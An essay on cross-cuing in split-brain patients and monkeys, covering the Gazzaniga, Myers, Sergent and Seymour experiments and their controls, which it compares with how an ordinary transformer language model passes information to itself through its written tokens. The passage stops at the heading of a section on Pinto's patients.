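# Cross-Cuing in Joint-Access Tests: When a System Passes Information to Itself Through Its Own Outputs

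## Joint access and how a system's outputs can imitate it

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two cerebral hemispheres. Neuroscientists call people who have had this operation split-brain patients, and since the early 1960s they have tested a small group of these patients to learn what each hemisphere can do without the other.

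In a typical trial, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while a picture flashes to the left of it. The picture reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most of these patients cannot speak, so the patient cannot name it. But the right hemisphere controls the left hand, and the patient can use that hand to draw what the picture showed. Once the drawing is in plain view, it also reaches the speaking left hemisphere, and the patient names the picture correctly. The course publisher Lumen Learning uses this sequence to introduce the split brain to students. The identity of the picture could have reached the left hemisphere by way of the hand, the paper and the eyes, without crossing between the hemispheres inside the head.

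This route depends on how recognizable the drawing is. A film transcript from Macmillan follows a patient called Joe, known in the research literature as JW. When the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed a word to Joe's right hemisphere, Joe said he had not seen anything, then drew a telephone. He looked at his drawing and guessed that it was a shoe. On another trial, the words "hour" and "glass" appeared together, one for each hemisphere, and Joe drew an hourglass. He named this drawing at once, but when Gazzaniga asked what he had seen on the screen, he answered "a glass". His speaking hemisphere had received only one of the words, and it seems to have got "hourglass" from the drawing. Other drawings by Joe bear on the separate question of how his hand came to draw an hourglass.

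### What the operation cuts

The operation varies in how much the surgeon cuts. In a callosotomy, the surgeon cuts only the corpus callosum. A commissurotomy also involves cutting the smaller bundles that join the two halves of the cortex, and some patients' operations fall between the two, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from several sides of the field.

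Each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are fixed. Gazzaniga (1967), in *The Split Brain in Man*, describes how he and Roger Sperry used this division. The patient looked at a central dot, and the stimulus appeared for a tenth of a second, too short a time for the eyes to turn towards it. Touch divides in much the same way. Detailed information about an object in the left hand goes to the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere gets only a crude signal that something is there and roughly where. Hearing hardly divides, since each ear sends signals to both hemispheres, so both can hear whatever the patient says aloud.

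Control of the body is less strictly divided between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere controls the hand and fingers on the opposite side, but both can move the upper arms (Gazzaniga, 1998). Either hemisphere may therefore be able to use either arm for a simple pointing task, so a correct gesture with the right hand is weak evidence that the left hemisphere knew the answer.

Much also stays connected below the cortex. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field, and can report it with either hand or in speech. They can also judge whether two line segments, one in each half of the field, would meet if extended. Most of them cannot tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of the dot are the same, although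 they can when both shapes are on one side. So the surgery blocks most detailed content but lets some coarse information through.

Patients also find ways around the block. In one series of tests, Gazzaniga flashed a red or green light to a patient's right hemisphere and asked him to name the colour. His first answers were at chance. After a few trials his score rose, but only when the examiner allowed a second guess. If the light was red and he happened to say "red", he kept that answer, but if he said "green", he frowned, shook his head and corrected himself. Gazzaniga proposed that the right hemisphere had seen the colour and could hear the wrong guess, and that the resulting frown cued the left hemisphere to change the answer. With only two colours, a frown after every wrong guess is enough to raise the score from 50% to 100%.

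Gazzaniga used the term cross-cuing for cases where one part of a divided system informs another through behaviour that the other part can perceive, such as speech, a movement or a gaze shift. Each cue may carry only a little information. De Haan and colleagues recount an experiment by MacKay and MacKay, who flashed a digit to Joe's right hemisphere and trained him to play a guessing game with himself, in which he guessed aloud and his left hand pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower". A player who halves the range each time needs at most four guesses to find any digit. De Haan and colleagues caution that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble only saying it, in which case the game helped him to speak but passed no information between two parties.

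The signal also need not be visible. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unifying control over the body* that the patients in recent experiments had lived with divided hemispheres for many years, long enough to learn cues as slight as a small movement of the eyes or facial muscles. Such a movement could easily encode where a stimulus appeared, but encoding what it was would be far harder unless the patient had only a few known items to choose from.

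### Joint access and the ways to pass a test of it

Two contents are jointly accessible when they are available together to one process that can use both for report, reasoning or action. A joint-access test is a task whose correct answer can be worked out from two contents together but not from either alone.

Suppose an experimenter flashes one digit from 1 to 9 on each side of the dot, choosing the two independently, and asks for their sum. Someone who has seen only a 7 knows that the sum is between 8 and 16, but all nine values are equally likely, so they will be right one time in nine. Someone who has seen neither digit does best by always answering 10, and will also be right one time in nine. The sum is a clean test because seeing only one digit doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer. Many real tests are less clean. Gazzaniga flashed the word "heart" across the dot so that "he"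 fell on the left and "art" on the right. Patients said they had seen "art", but when he asked them to point with the left hand to the card that showed the word, they pointed to "he". Neither response combined the halves. If a patient had answered "heart", that would have been weaker evidence of joint access than a correct sum, because someone who had seen only "art" could have guessed it from the limited number of words with that ending.

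A system can reach a correct answer in several ways, and only one of them is joint access in the plain sense, in which both contents reach a single process by internal paths and that process combines them. A person with an intact callosum presumably adds the two digits this way. A split-brain patient might too if the digits crossed below the cortex, though the failures at comparing shapes suggest that such detail rarely crosses.

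Another way is a relay through outputs, the general form of cross-cuing. One content leaves the system as output, re-enters as input, and only then meets the second content. The patient's left hand traces a 7 on the table, the left hemisphere receives the sight of it, and the patient adds the 5 that this hemisphere already had. The answer is right, and it does come from a process that has both digits. But that process has them because of the tracing. Cover the hand and the answer should fall back to chance. (Whether the arrangement as a whole might still deserve the name of joint access is a philosophical question that needs the evidence first.)

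A system can also appear to have joint access when no process ever has both contents. Two parts of the system can each contribute to an output that an observer reads as one answer. If the task were to write the two digits side by side, one hand could write the 7 and the other the 5, and "75" would appear on the page although neither hemisphere had both digits. Drawings and spelled words can also be assembled by placing separate parts next to each other, but a sum can't, because neither the 7 nor the 5 is a part of "12".

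Finally, a system may answer correctly without using the two contents on that trial, either by guessing or from memory. Guesses often succeed when there are few possible answers, so a score should be compared with the score expected from guessing alone. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of what language models can do without written reasoning, includes this baseline in its definitions, under which a task with sixty equally likely answers has a baseline of one in sixty. Memory is harder to rule out. A patient may have encountered the same pair on an earlier day, and a language model's training text may have included the question with its answer.

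Joint-access tests concern access, meaning the availability of information for use, rather than felt experience, or what it is like to be the system. A 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, likewise treats access as purely functional and takes no position on how it relates to experience. Split-brain research shows why the distinction matters. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious perspective or two. They also describe recurrent processing theory, on which a single mind may experience contents that it cannot bring together for report. On that theory, a patient could fail every joint-access test and still have a unified experience. A patient's own impression is also a poor guide. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient known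 as DDC did very badly at matching stimuli on opposite sides of the fixation dot but felt very confident that he was doing it well. The result of a joint-access test bears directly on what a system can use together, but it bears on experience only with the help of a further theory.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector at one text position and one layer is called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state encodes little more than the token at its position. By the top, it holds the information used to predict the next token. A final multiplication turns the top hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted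 into probabilities, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model then makes another forward pass, with the new token included in its input, to produce the next one.

Attention lets the model use earlier text when it processes each position. At every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The output at position i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are the softmax (a function that makes scores positive and scales them to sum to one) of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d over the positions j ≤ i, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that the top hidden state at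 the last position can therefore reflect all the preceding text, although it sits above a single token.

The keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them, for every past token at every layer, in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute all the earlier positions each time it added a token (*Beyond Speedup*, 2026).

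The comparison with the split brain depends on a restriction in attention. As He and colleagues put it, a hidden state can draw on earlier positions only as they stood one layer below. If a 40-layer model forms an intermediate result in layer 25 while processing the hundredth token, layers 26 to 40 can read that result at any later position through the cache, but layers 1 to 25 cannot. A result that forms only in layer 40 has no layer above to read it, so it can affect later computation only by influencing which token the model writes. That token then enters layer 1 at the next position like any other piece of text. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes the same coupling: the vector that enters the bottom layer at the next step depends strictly on the token chosen. Anything else in the top hidden state does not reach later positions unless a lower layer already had it.

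Information inside the model moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only as a written token. Writing tokens is also the only way for the model to take more sequential steps than it has layers.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate this arrangement in *State over Tokens* with a person in a room who has a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Only the board carries anything from one interval to the next. Levy and colleagues argue that the tokens a model writes before its answer have the same role as the board, and that the cache doesn't change this because it holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens.

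What a language model recomputes or fetches from its cache can include information that the text never states. For example, suppose a model is asked "Where was Russ's spouse born?" If it identifies the spouse while processing the word "spouse", the hidden states at that position may encode the name, and the upper layers at later positions can use it. A model that answers correctly this way has not passed the name to itself through its outputs, even though every hidden state involved is a function of the tokens in the text.

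Some newer designs relax the restriction. *Think-at-Hard*, a 2025 paper on looped transformers, describes models that run an inner loop before writing each token, so the result of one pass through the layers can return to the bottom layer without becoming text. The comparison that follows is with ordinary models, which have no such loop.

In both the patient and an ordinary language model, a content can arise at a place with no internal path to the process that needs it, and can reach that process by going outside the system. In the patient, the connection between two hemispheres working side by side has been cut. The model has one set of layers that runs repeatedly, and its design includes no internal path from the top layers back to the bottom ones. A model that has to combine two contents may put one of them in its written reasoning (the intermediate steps before its answer), read it back,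 and only then reach the right conclusion. It may equally have had both available together before it wrote anything, just as a person with an intact callosum can draw a picture and then name it without needing the drawing. Does the model need its written reasoning as the patient needed the drawing?

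## Head movements in monkeys and silent counting in patient LB

One of the earliest accounts of cross-cuing explained a puzzling result in monkeys. Surgeons had cut the animals' corpus callosum, smaller forebrain bundles and optic chiasm, where half the fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain. Each eye then sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side, so covering one eye confined vision to one hemisphere. Even with one eye covered, the monkeys could reach accurately with either hand. This was puzzling because each hemisphere has fine control only of the opposite hand, so a monkey using only its left eye should have reached well with its right hand and badly with its left.

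Gazzaniga (1969), in *Cross-Cuing Mechanisms and Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Control in Split-Brain Monkeys*, set out to explain how a hemisphere can guide the hand on its own side. In earlier work, he had damaged large areas of the frontal and parietal lobes in one hemisphere, and that hemisphere could still guide this hand, so direct control through its own motor fibres seemed unlikely. The reaching also continued after he extended the cut down to the medulla, at the base of the brain, so a path through the structures that still joined the two sides seemed unlikely too. He proposed that the seeing hemisphere turns the eyes and head towards the target, and that the other hemisphere senses the resulting position of the eyes, head and neck, which is enough for it to aim the hand.

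### Holding the head still

If head movements carry information about the target's location, holding the head still should impair reaching. Each monkey sat 17.5 cm from a row of ten levers, which stretched from 38 degrees left of centre to 38 degrees right. When the monkey pressed a starting lever, one of the ten lit up at random, and pressing the lit lever earned it grape juice. Dividers between the levers forced it to use a finger rather than swipe. A metal cap, bolted to screws in the skull, connected the head to the ball-and-socket joint of a camera mount. The head could move freely when the joint was loose, but when it was tightened the monkey could look around only by moving its eyes.

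Gazzaniga tested four split-brain monkeys and three controls: one with no operation, one with only the callosum cut, and one with the chiasm cut but most of the callosum intact. The controls reached accurately with every pairing of eye and hand, whether the head was free or held, except that one did worse with lights in the half of the field its open eye could not see.

The split-brain monkeys also did well when the open eye and the hand were on opposite sides, so that one hemisphere both saw the light and steered the hand. Fixing the head in place had little effect on their performance as long as the light fell in the half of the field that the eye could still see. When the eye and hand were on the same side, the monkeys were fairly accurate in that half of the field with the head free, but made large errors across the whole panel once Gazzaniga fixed the head. Even with the head free, they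 groped towards the lever with their fingers spread instead of striking it cleanly.

The clamp left reaches in the opposite-side pairing largely intact, which suggests that it didn't impair the other reaches just by making the monkeys clumsy or upset. The order of testing also strengthens the result, because the animals usually did the free-head trials first, and practice should have helped them when the head was held. But the size of the drop is hard to judge, because Gazzaniga left his graphs out of the paper and printed no percentages.

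Gazzaniga considered whether the seeing hemisphere could control the arm on its own side well enough to direct it roughly to the right place, but that would not explain why holding the head made the reach worse. His result shows that head position contributed, but not that it fully explained the monkeys' reaching, since they improved with practice even while the head was fixed. He attributed this recovery to eye position, the one cue he had left them. Keeping a monkey's eyes still would have been difficult, so he pointed to experiments with split-brain patients in a nearly identical set-up. The patients reached very poorly when their heads were held and they were not allowed to move their eyes.

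### How a count can carry a digit

Turning the head is enough to pick out a lever, but the two hemispheres need a shared code to pass on a digit. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard reported that one patient, LB, seemed to have found one. Volz and colleagues, who include both men, describe the results. LB and another patient, CC, could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left of the screen, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when it appeared on the right, where the speaking hemisphere saw it directly. LB could also name any digit from 2 to 9 on the left, and his response time rose linearly with the size of the digit. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

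Suppose the right hemisphere has seen the digit 5. The left hemisphere counts silently from 2, and no signal reaches it until 5, when LB says "five". The signal can be the same for every digit because its timing identifies the number. It could arrive at any of eight moments, and if these are equally likely, its timing provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, as much as three yes/no answers can supply. For this to work, the right hemisphere must be able to follow the count. It might sense the slight speech movements that go with silent counting, or it might count along at the same pace.

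Counting takes time, and this is where the slope comes from. If each step lasts c and everything else takes T₀, then digit n comes up at step n − 1 and the response time is

T(n) = T₀ + c(n − 1).

This is a straight line with slope c. If each step took 150 milliseconds, LB would need 1,050 milliseconds longer for a 9 than for a 2. A left hemisphere that had received the whole digit would not need to go through the smaller ones first.

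A patient who used the halving strategy from Joe's guessing game instead of counting would need exactly three answers for any of the eight digits, so the responses would be equally slow for all of them. Response times that rise with the digit are therefore good evidence of counting, but flat response times do not rule out every kind of cue.

Volz and colleagues say it was unclear whether LB's signal was muscle activity too slight to notice or travelled inside the brain, below the cortex. The distinction matters a great deal for joint access. If a muscle twitched and the left hemisphere felt it, LB relayed the digit through an output. If the signal stayed inside the brain, he had an internal path that carried so little information that he needed to count to get a digit through it. The slope would be the same either way, so it can't show which route he used.

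### Which hemisphere did the naming?

Two doctoral theses from the California Institute of Technology reached opposite conclusions about how LB and others managed to name things on the left. Johnson (1980), in *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects*, tested LB and three other patients at least 12 years after their operations. When a number came from a set of two, LB took 925 milliseconds to name it on the left and 695 on the right, a difference within the range that Gazzaniga and Hillyard had found. When it came from a set of seven, he took 1,320 milliseconds on the left and 650 on the right. The larger set slowed him by about 400 milliseconds on the left and not at all on the right, as one would expect if he was searching through candidates.

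But Johnson found that the patients' speed did not depend on the order of the numbers, and he concluded that they were not counting. This finding does not rule out a search that took the candidates in a different order each time, since such a search would slow down with a larger set without favouring the small numbers. LB's results with letters are harder to explain by any search. He took 1,835 milliseconds to name a letter from a set of two and 1,830 to name one from a set of eight. A speculative explanation is that LB ran through much the same list both times, because Johnson usually did not tell the patients which letters to expect.

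Johnson thought it more likely that LB's right hemisphere was producing speech itself. His best evidence came from trials with a number on each side. LB named both numbers correctly on 67 of 86 trials, but when asked to say whether they were the same or different, he was right only 47% of the time, about what guessing would produce (50%). Each hemisphere could have supplied one of the names, but judging a match is a joint-access test. Another patient, NG, showed the opposite pattern. Responding with a switch, she correctly judged whether two numbers matched on 79% of 245 trials, but when Johnson asked her to name them, she almost always gave the right-hand number twice.

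Myers (1984), in *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere*, tested which hemisphere was answering. He showed LB one of eight digits on the left and asked for a word that rhymed with it instead of its name. Earlier tests had shown that the right hemisphere in these patients couldn't even recognize rhymes. LB gave a suitable rhyme on 22 of 24 trials. On 67% of trials, he could also use his right hand to pick out the digit from a display shown only to his left hemisphere. The left hemisphere had evidently obtained the digit. These tests count heavily against Johnson's account, at least for LB's digits. Myers pointed out that rehearsing candidates or sending information below the cortex could also explain the slow responses that Johnson had attributed to right-hemisphere speech.

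Myers also retested LB's ability to compare, flashing a letter on each side, and LB now judged correctly on 18 of 24 trials. He said he first had to identify both letters. If so, he had turned a comparison between hemispheres into a comparison between two names that his left hemisphere could use. Both contents were in one process by the time he compared them, but getting the left-hand letter there had taken a separate step.

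Myers believed that the information crossed through the brainstem, and he explained differently why a number "stands out". He thought the left hemisphere receives a partial impression, like having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The impression is too vague for the left hemisphere to produce the name, but good enough for it to recognize the name during rehearsal. On this view, the right hemisphere doesn't have to follow the count or signal at the right moment, because the left hemisphere compares each number with an impression it already has.

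His case for the brainstem depends on ruling out behavioural cues. He discarded and repeated any trial with unusual movements of the hands, eyes or face, or with extra delay. This would have removed cues an observer could see, but not necessarily slighter ones.

### Cues in longer conversations

In other sessions Myers let patients look at a picture or word on the left for several seconds and then talk about it. Some of the cues were visible. LB worked out that one picture showed ice cream after he noticed the fingers of his right hand curling as if around a cone, though he insisted that the ice cream was in a goblet. A bag of popcorn set his jaw moving, a cue that reached his left hemisphere but that he could not interpret. When Myers asked what he was doing, LB said he was thinking about his back teeth and running his tongue along them, and he did not know why.

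Sometimes LB searched by category. When shown the word "spinach", he reported the colour green, worked through shapes and types of food, and settled on a vegetable. He then got the letters "s-p", which Myers supposed he had found by running through the alphabet, and then the rest of the word. This kind of search can reach one word among thousands because each step narrows the list for the next.

When NG had only two letters to choose from, she sometimes named the wrong one on almost every trial. She would have scored close to zero, but her answers distinguished the two letters almost perfectly. About one bit was therefore reaching her left hemisphere, which had attached the names the wrong way round. On another trial, with the word "cake" on the left, she said "a sweet dessert" and began to list desserts. She said "ice cream, cake" and then, with sudden confidence, "Ice cream!" Myers thought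 that a signal had come at the right word and that its timing had confused the left hemisphere. We would expect this kind of error when a signal's timing has to indicate which item it refers to.

The conversation was another channel. Both hemispheres hear speech, so a spoken guess could give the right hemisphere a candidate answer, and an examiner's question could supply one that neither hemisphere had thought of.

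### Blocking the cue, enlarging the set and timing the answer

The monkey and human experiments supply three controls, all of which have equivalents for language models. The most direct is to block the suspected cue and see whether performance falls, as Gazzaniga did by fixing the monkeys' heads. Myers did the same in a single trial with LB, who began to write on the table with a finger while looking at a packet of chewing gum on the left. Myers told him to stop. LB could still describe a sweet, stringy texture and a taste of artificial cherry, but he never named the gum. One trial cannot show that the writing would have given him the name. Blocking can also miss a cue that nobody has thought of, and Gazzaniga's monkeys could still use their eyes when their heads were fixed. A fall in performance is strong evidence of a relay, provided that the restraint does not impair a comparison task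 that needs no cue. If performance holds up, this shows only that the patient could do without that particular cue.

Enlarging the set of possible answers works differently, by making the code harder to use. When Myers told LB only that he would see drawings of common objects, LB named none of the eight drawings, though each appeared three times. After Myers had shown him the drawings and told him their names, LB named them all. His right hemisphere saw the same drawings as before, but his left hemisphere now had a short list to go through. NG depended even more on a short list. When she knew the possible digits in advance, she named every digit from a set of two, 62% from a set of three and 29% from a set of eight.

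Cues are therefore easiest to learn when a small set is repeated, as Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues (1995) note about Johnson's tests in *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli*. They showed JW pictures he could not predict, while a bite bar limited silent speech and mirrors kept each picture in his left visual field however his eyes moved. He still named 26 of 100 line drawings. They concluded that his right hemisphere had gained some control of speech, although they thought that cues and transfer below the cortex also helped. A large set rules out simple counting, but a patient can still name the pictures in several other ways.

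Timing the answer requires no restraint and can show what kind of code a patient is using, as the slope did for LB. It can also reveal a search that goes beyond the expected list. Johnson had told LB to expect red, blue or green, and LB named these in about 1.3 seconds when they appeared on the left. When Johnson unexpectedly showed yellow, LB named it correctly both times, but only after 4.8 and 6.9 seconds.

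A short response time is much weaker evidence. When Johnson asked whether a number was odd or even, or whether it was at least 5, LB took 915 milliseconds on the left and 880 on the right, which did not differ reliably. Johnson supposed that the left hemisphere gave these answers too, using a simple plus-or-minus signal that came through the midbrain. If he was right, one bit can pass between the hemispheres too quickly for response times to reveal it, so the absence of a delay cannot establish that the speaking hemisphere saw the stimulus itself. The absence of a delay became a point of contention in a dispute in 2017 and 2018.

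## Patient JW's drawings of a bow and arrow and of a hot dog

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether the divided hemispheres could share abstract information, such as the value of a number, even if they could not share what it looked like. In a 1990 paper, "Furtive incursions into bicameral minds", the Montreal neuropsychologist Justine Sergent argued that they could. She tested LB, NG and a third patient, AA, more than twenty years after their operations. She flashed a digit on each side of the dot and asked questions that seemed to need both digits.

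All three patients scored above chance when judging which digit was higher. In another task, they judged whether the digits matched, and the wording of the question seemed to matter. LB and NG beat chance when Sergent asked whether the digits were equal or unequal, but not when she asked whether they were the same or different, although the two questions have the same answer. (Accounts of LB conflict, and some credit him with both judgments.) Sergent proposed that pathways below the cortex can carry a digit's value but carry its shape poorly or not at all, and that the word "equal" turns patients' attention to value. If she was right, these patients had joint access to the two values by an internal path and did not need a behavioural cue.

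### Two words and one hand

In 1995 Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga tested whether word meanings cross between the hemispheres by asking for drawings instead of judgments. As Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga describe the procedure in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (2000), JW saw two words at once, such as "tooth" and "brush", one on each side, and drew what he had seen. A substantial number of his drawings combined the two words. When one hemisphere received "bow" and the other "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow. Gazzaniga recalls in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) that one hemisphere seemed to have combined the words and directed the drawing.

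JW drew many more of these combined pictures when he could see the paper than when the experimenters hid it, which was the first sign that he had not combined the words before he began to draw. If he had, hiding the paper might have made his lines untidy, but it should not have changed what he was trying to draw.

Kingstone and Gazzaniga then chose word pairs whose combined meaning neither word suggests on its own, such as "break" and "fast". JW never drew the combined meaning for any of them. For "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper. For "hot" and "dog", according to Volz and colleagues, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it.

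The fire is easy to explain, because JW's right hemisphere had seen "hot" and it controls the left hand. But the same hand also drew the dog, and only his left hemisphere had seen "dog". Kingstone and Gazzaniga concluded that the hemispheres had taken turns with one hand. The bow and arrow could have been drawn the same way, with each hemisphere adding its own object, and the picture looked like a single idea only because a bow and an arrow belong together.

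This explanation requires the left hemisphere to draw with the left hand, whose fingers it cannot finely control. A rough sketch may depend mostly on the upper arm, which both hemispheres can move. Miller and Kingstone (2005), in *Taking the high road on subcortical transfer*, tested this directly and found that each hemisphere could draw words with either hand. De Haan and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether, in general, a hemisphere can guide the same-side hand without help from the other. They note that both hemispheres are active when a healthy person moves one arm, and that damage to one hemisphere can impair the arm on its own side, but neither fact proves that a hemisphere can control that arm alone.

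Seeing the paper may also have told one hemisphere about the other's word, besides helping JW place his lines. If the right hemisphere drew a bow, the left could see it and fit its arrow to the string. The left hemisphere would then have its own word and a picture of the other, relayed through JW's own output. With "hot" and "dog", the same relay would deliver a picture of a fire instead of the word "hot", and someone who has read "dog" and sees a fire has little reason to think of a sausage. JW's failure to draw a hot dog is therefore good evidence that the two words were not combined inside his brain, but weaker evidence that nothing passed between the hemispheres by way of the page.

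Miller and Kingstone describe the drawing as a dog panting in the heat, while another account describes a dog simply placed on top of a fire. If the dog was panting, the hemisphere that drew it had probably registered the heat too, perhaps by looking at the fire. Drawing a dog on top of a fire would not require this exchange of information. Each description comes from a paper co-written by one of the two original experimenters, so it is hard to choose between them.

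### Answers that two parts cannot make side by side

The bow and arrow was a poor joint-access test because two separate answers, drawn on one sheet, look the same as one combined answer. A good test needs an answer that nobody could produce by placing the two parts next to each other.

A joint-access test also needs an answer that neither part suggests alone. The hourglass that JW drew in Gazzaniga's film, after seeing "hour" and "glass", doesn't meet this requirement. An hour has no shape, so someone who had read only "hour" might well draw an hourglass. Likewise, a toothbrush is a reasonable drawing of "brush". "Breakfast" avoids both problems, because a picture of someone breaking a thing beside someone running fast is not a picture of a meal, and neither word suggests one.

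A patient might still fail such a test because he doesn't think of compound words, or finds them hard to draw. Gazzaniga checked this by flashing "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere alone. The left hand drew a rifle, not a burning arm, so one hemisphere could combine two words when it received both.

Funnell and colleagues provide a second check. They gave the harder word pairs to a woman whose history matches that of VP, a patient whose surgeon had unintentionally left some callosal fibres uncut. They monitored her eyes to ensure that each hemisphere saw only one word. In their main account, they report that she drew the combined object on every trial, though the caption to one illustration has "frequently". Her drawings included a breakfast and a cockpit. The task can therefore show when a patient combines the words, which gives JW's failure to do so more weight. Funnell and colleagues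 attribute her success to the spared fibres, since JW, who had none, showed no transfer on the same task.

### The number tasks with JW, VP and DR

Drawings test only part of Sergent's claim, which rested largely on numbers. Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994), in *The disconnection syndrome*, had already tried to reproduce her number results in three other patients. Brain scans showed that the callosum was completely cut in JW, while VP had some spared fibres near the front and back, and DR had a small spared area near the front. The patients answered by pressing one of two buttons. In some blocks both digits appeared on the same side, which showed whether each hemisphere could do the task when it saw both.

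Asking which of two digits is higher turns out to be a weak joint-access test. Suppose a patient sees only one digit, d, and knows that the other is a different digit from 1 to 9. If d is 8, seven of the eight possible partners are lower, so "this one is higher" will be right seven times in eight. In general the best guess is right with probability

max(d − 1, 9 − d) / 8.

Averaged over the nine digits, this comes to 56/72, or 78%. JW scored 73% with his right hand and 78% with his left, and he told the experimenters that he was using this strategy. When the two digits were identical and he responded with his right hand, he chose the left side on 85% of trials with digits from 1 to 4 but on only 13% with digits from 6 to 9, as we would expect if his left hemisphere was judging only by the digit on the right.

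Seymour and colleagues removed the advantage by using only neighbouring digits. If someone sees a 6, the other digit is equally likely to be a 5 or a 7. They did not score trials containing a 1 or a 9, because seeing one of these digits is still enough to know the answer. In another task, they paired a digit with a group of dots, so the patient had to match them by number rather than shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the two items appeared on opposite sides. Guessing would produce 50% on every task.

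| Task | JW, right / left hand | VP, right / left hand | DR, right / left hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the digits the same or different? | 47.6 / 53.6 | 55.4 / 44.1 | 50.5 / 48.6 |
| Are the digits equal or unequal? | 52.4 / 44.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Which of two neighbouring digits is higher? | 49.1 / 55.5 | 59.9 / 57.0 | not tested / 51.2 |
| Do the digit and the dots show the same number? | 50.0 / 55.4 | 52.5 / not tested | not tested / 50.5 |

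Only VP's scores on neighbouring digits differed reliably from chance. Her 60% is a small effect, the score she would get by knowing the answer on one trial in five and guessing on the rest. When both digits were on the same side, she scored between 84% and 94%. Seymour and colleagues could not rule out that her spared fibres had carried the information.

JW's failures are the most informative because his callosum was fully cut and each hemisphere could compare neighbouring digits with at least 95% accuracy when it received both. Accuracy depended somewhat on whether he used the hand on the same side as the hemisphere or the opposite one, but not enough to matter here.

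He scored only 75% with his right hand for digits on the left, but that is still far above his scores across the midline. DR's results are less informative because she scored only about 61% on neighbouring digits even when both were on the same side, and her right hemisphere could not judge sameness at all.

Seymour and colleagues also tested two of Sergent's suggestions. She thought a brief flash might not leave enough time for information to cross, so they used an eye tracker and moving mirrors to keep each digit on its own side for as long as JW needed. He looked about three times longer than before but scored 54.6%, no better than chance. She also thought asking about equality would help. JW insisted that "equal" and "same" meant the same thing, and coaching him to think about values made no difference.

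### Which of Sergent's results remain

Shared control of a hand can explain combined drawings, because the two hemispheres can take turns adding parts. It does not explain Sergent's number results, where each response is a single button press. If those presses are correct more often than either digit alone would allow, something must have combined the effects of both digits.

The one-digit strategy accounts for scores up to 78% on the higher-or-lower task, and Sergent had not chosen her digits to prevent it. But Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that some of her scores were higher. They suggest that each hemisphere may become readier to respond as its digit gets larger, and that the readier one acts first. Two people could compare numbered cards this way without showing them to each other. If they agreed to call out sooner for higher numbers, the first to call would have the higher card.

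Such a race would produce an answer that depends on both digits and cannot be split into parts, yet involves no joint access. This is another reason to prefer a sum to a comparison, since a race picks a winner but does not add the digits. The idea is speculative, though, and it fits Sergent's equality task less well, because one hemisphere can respond before the other whether or not the digits match, and knowing one digit does not help if matches and mismatches are equally common for every digit.

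LB might instead have identified the left-hand digit by silent counting and then compared the two digits in his left hemisphere, but the timing seems to count against this. According to Marcel's *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (1994), Sergent reported that LB needed two to five seconds to identify a digit on the left but made all the comparison responses in under two seconds. Counting also wouldn't explain the scores of AA and NG, who could neither point to the left-hand digit nor draw it.

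Another possibility is that LB had some callosal fibres left. Two early scans showed a small patch of filmy material near the back of his callosum, while a third showed a complete cut. However, Sergent's patients had also lost the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle between the hemispheres, whereas JW, VP and DR still had theirs. The patients with more connections left did worse, which does not clearly support the sceptics, and Seymour and colleagues admit they cannot fully explain the difference.

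The disagreement may be partly due to the small number of patients. Corballis (2010) recalls that he and Sergent found mental rotation only in the right hemisphere of one split-brain patient, and that later tests of other patients showed it in neither hemisphere. So even if LB has an ability, JW may not have it.

Even if Sergent's patients did compare the values, they may not have had both available for report. The philosopher Hurley (1994) used the results to ask whether consciousness could be only partly unified. The psychologist Marcel objected that, after decades of testing, the patients might have been guessing without being told to. Sergent told him she doubted the patients were conscious of both sides at once. Information that improves a guess but cannot support a report or an inference does not count as joint access as defined here.

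Sergent's position is strongest for spatial judgments. She and others found that patients could judge whether line segments were aligned across the midline. In a 1984 experiment by Jeffrey Holtzman, JW could also say whether a small group of Xs on the left was above, below or level with a matching group on the right, and he did best when the difference was large. He described the group on the left as a "shadowy blob". Some information about position evidently reached a process that could compare the two sides, but the information was too coarse to identify small shapes.

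Volz and colleagues point out that shared control of a hand cannot explain spoken answers either. JW could name a digit flashed on the left if he knew which two digits were possible, but he could not say whether it matched a digit on the right. Seymour and colleagues suggest that his right hemisphere prepared one of two spoken responses without passing the digit itself to the left hemisphere. The left hemisphere could then say the correct word without having the digit it needed for the comparison.

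## The dispute over Pinto's patients

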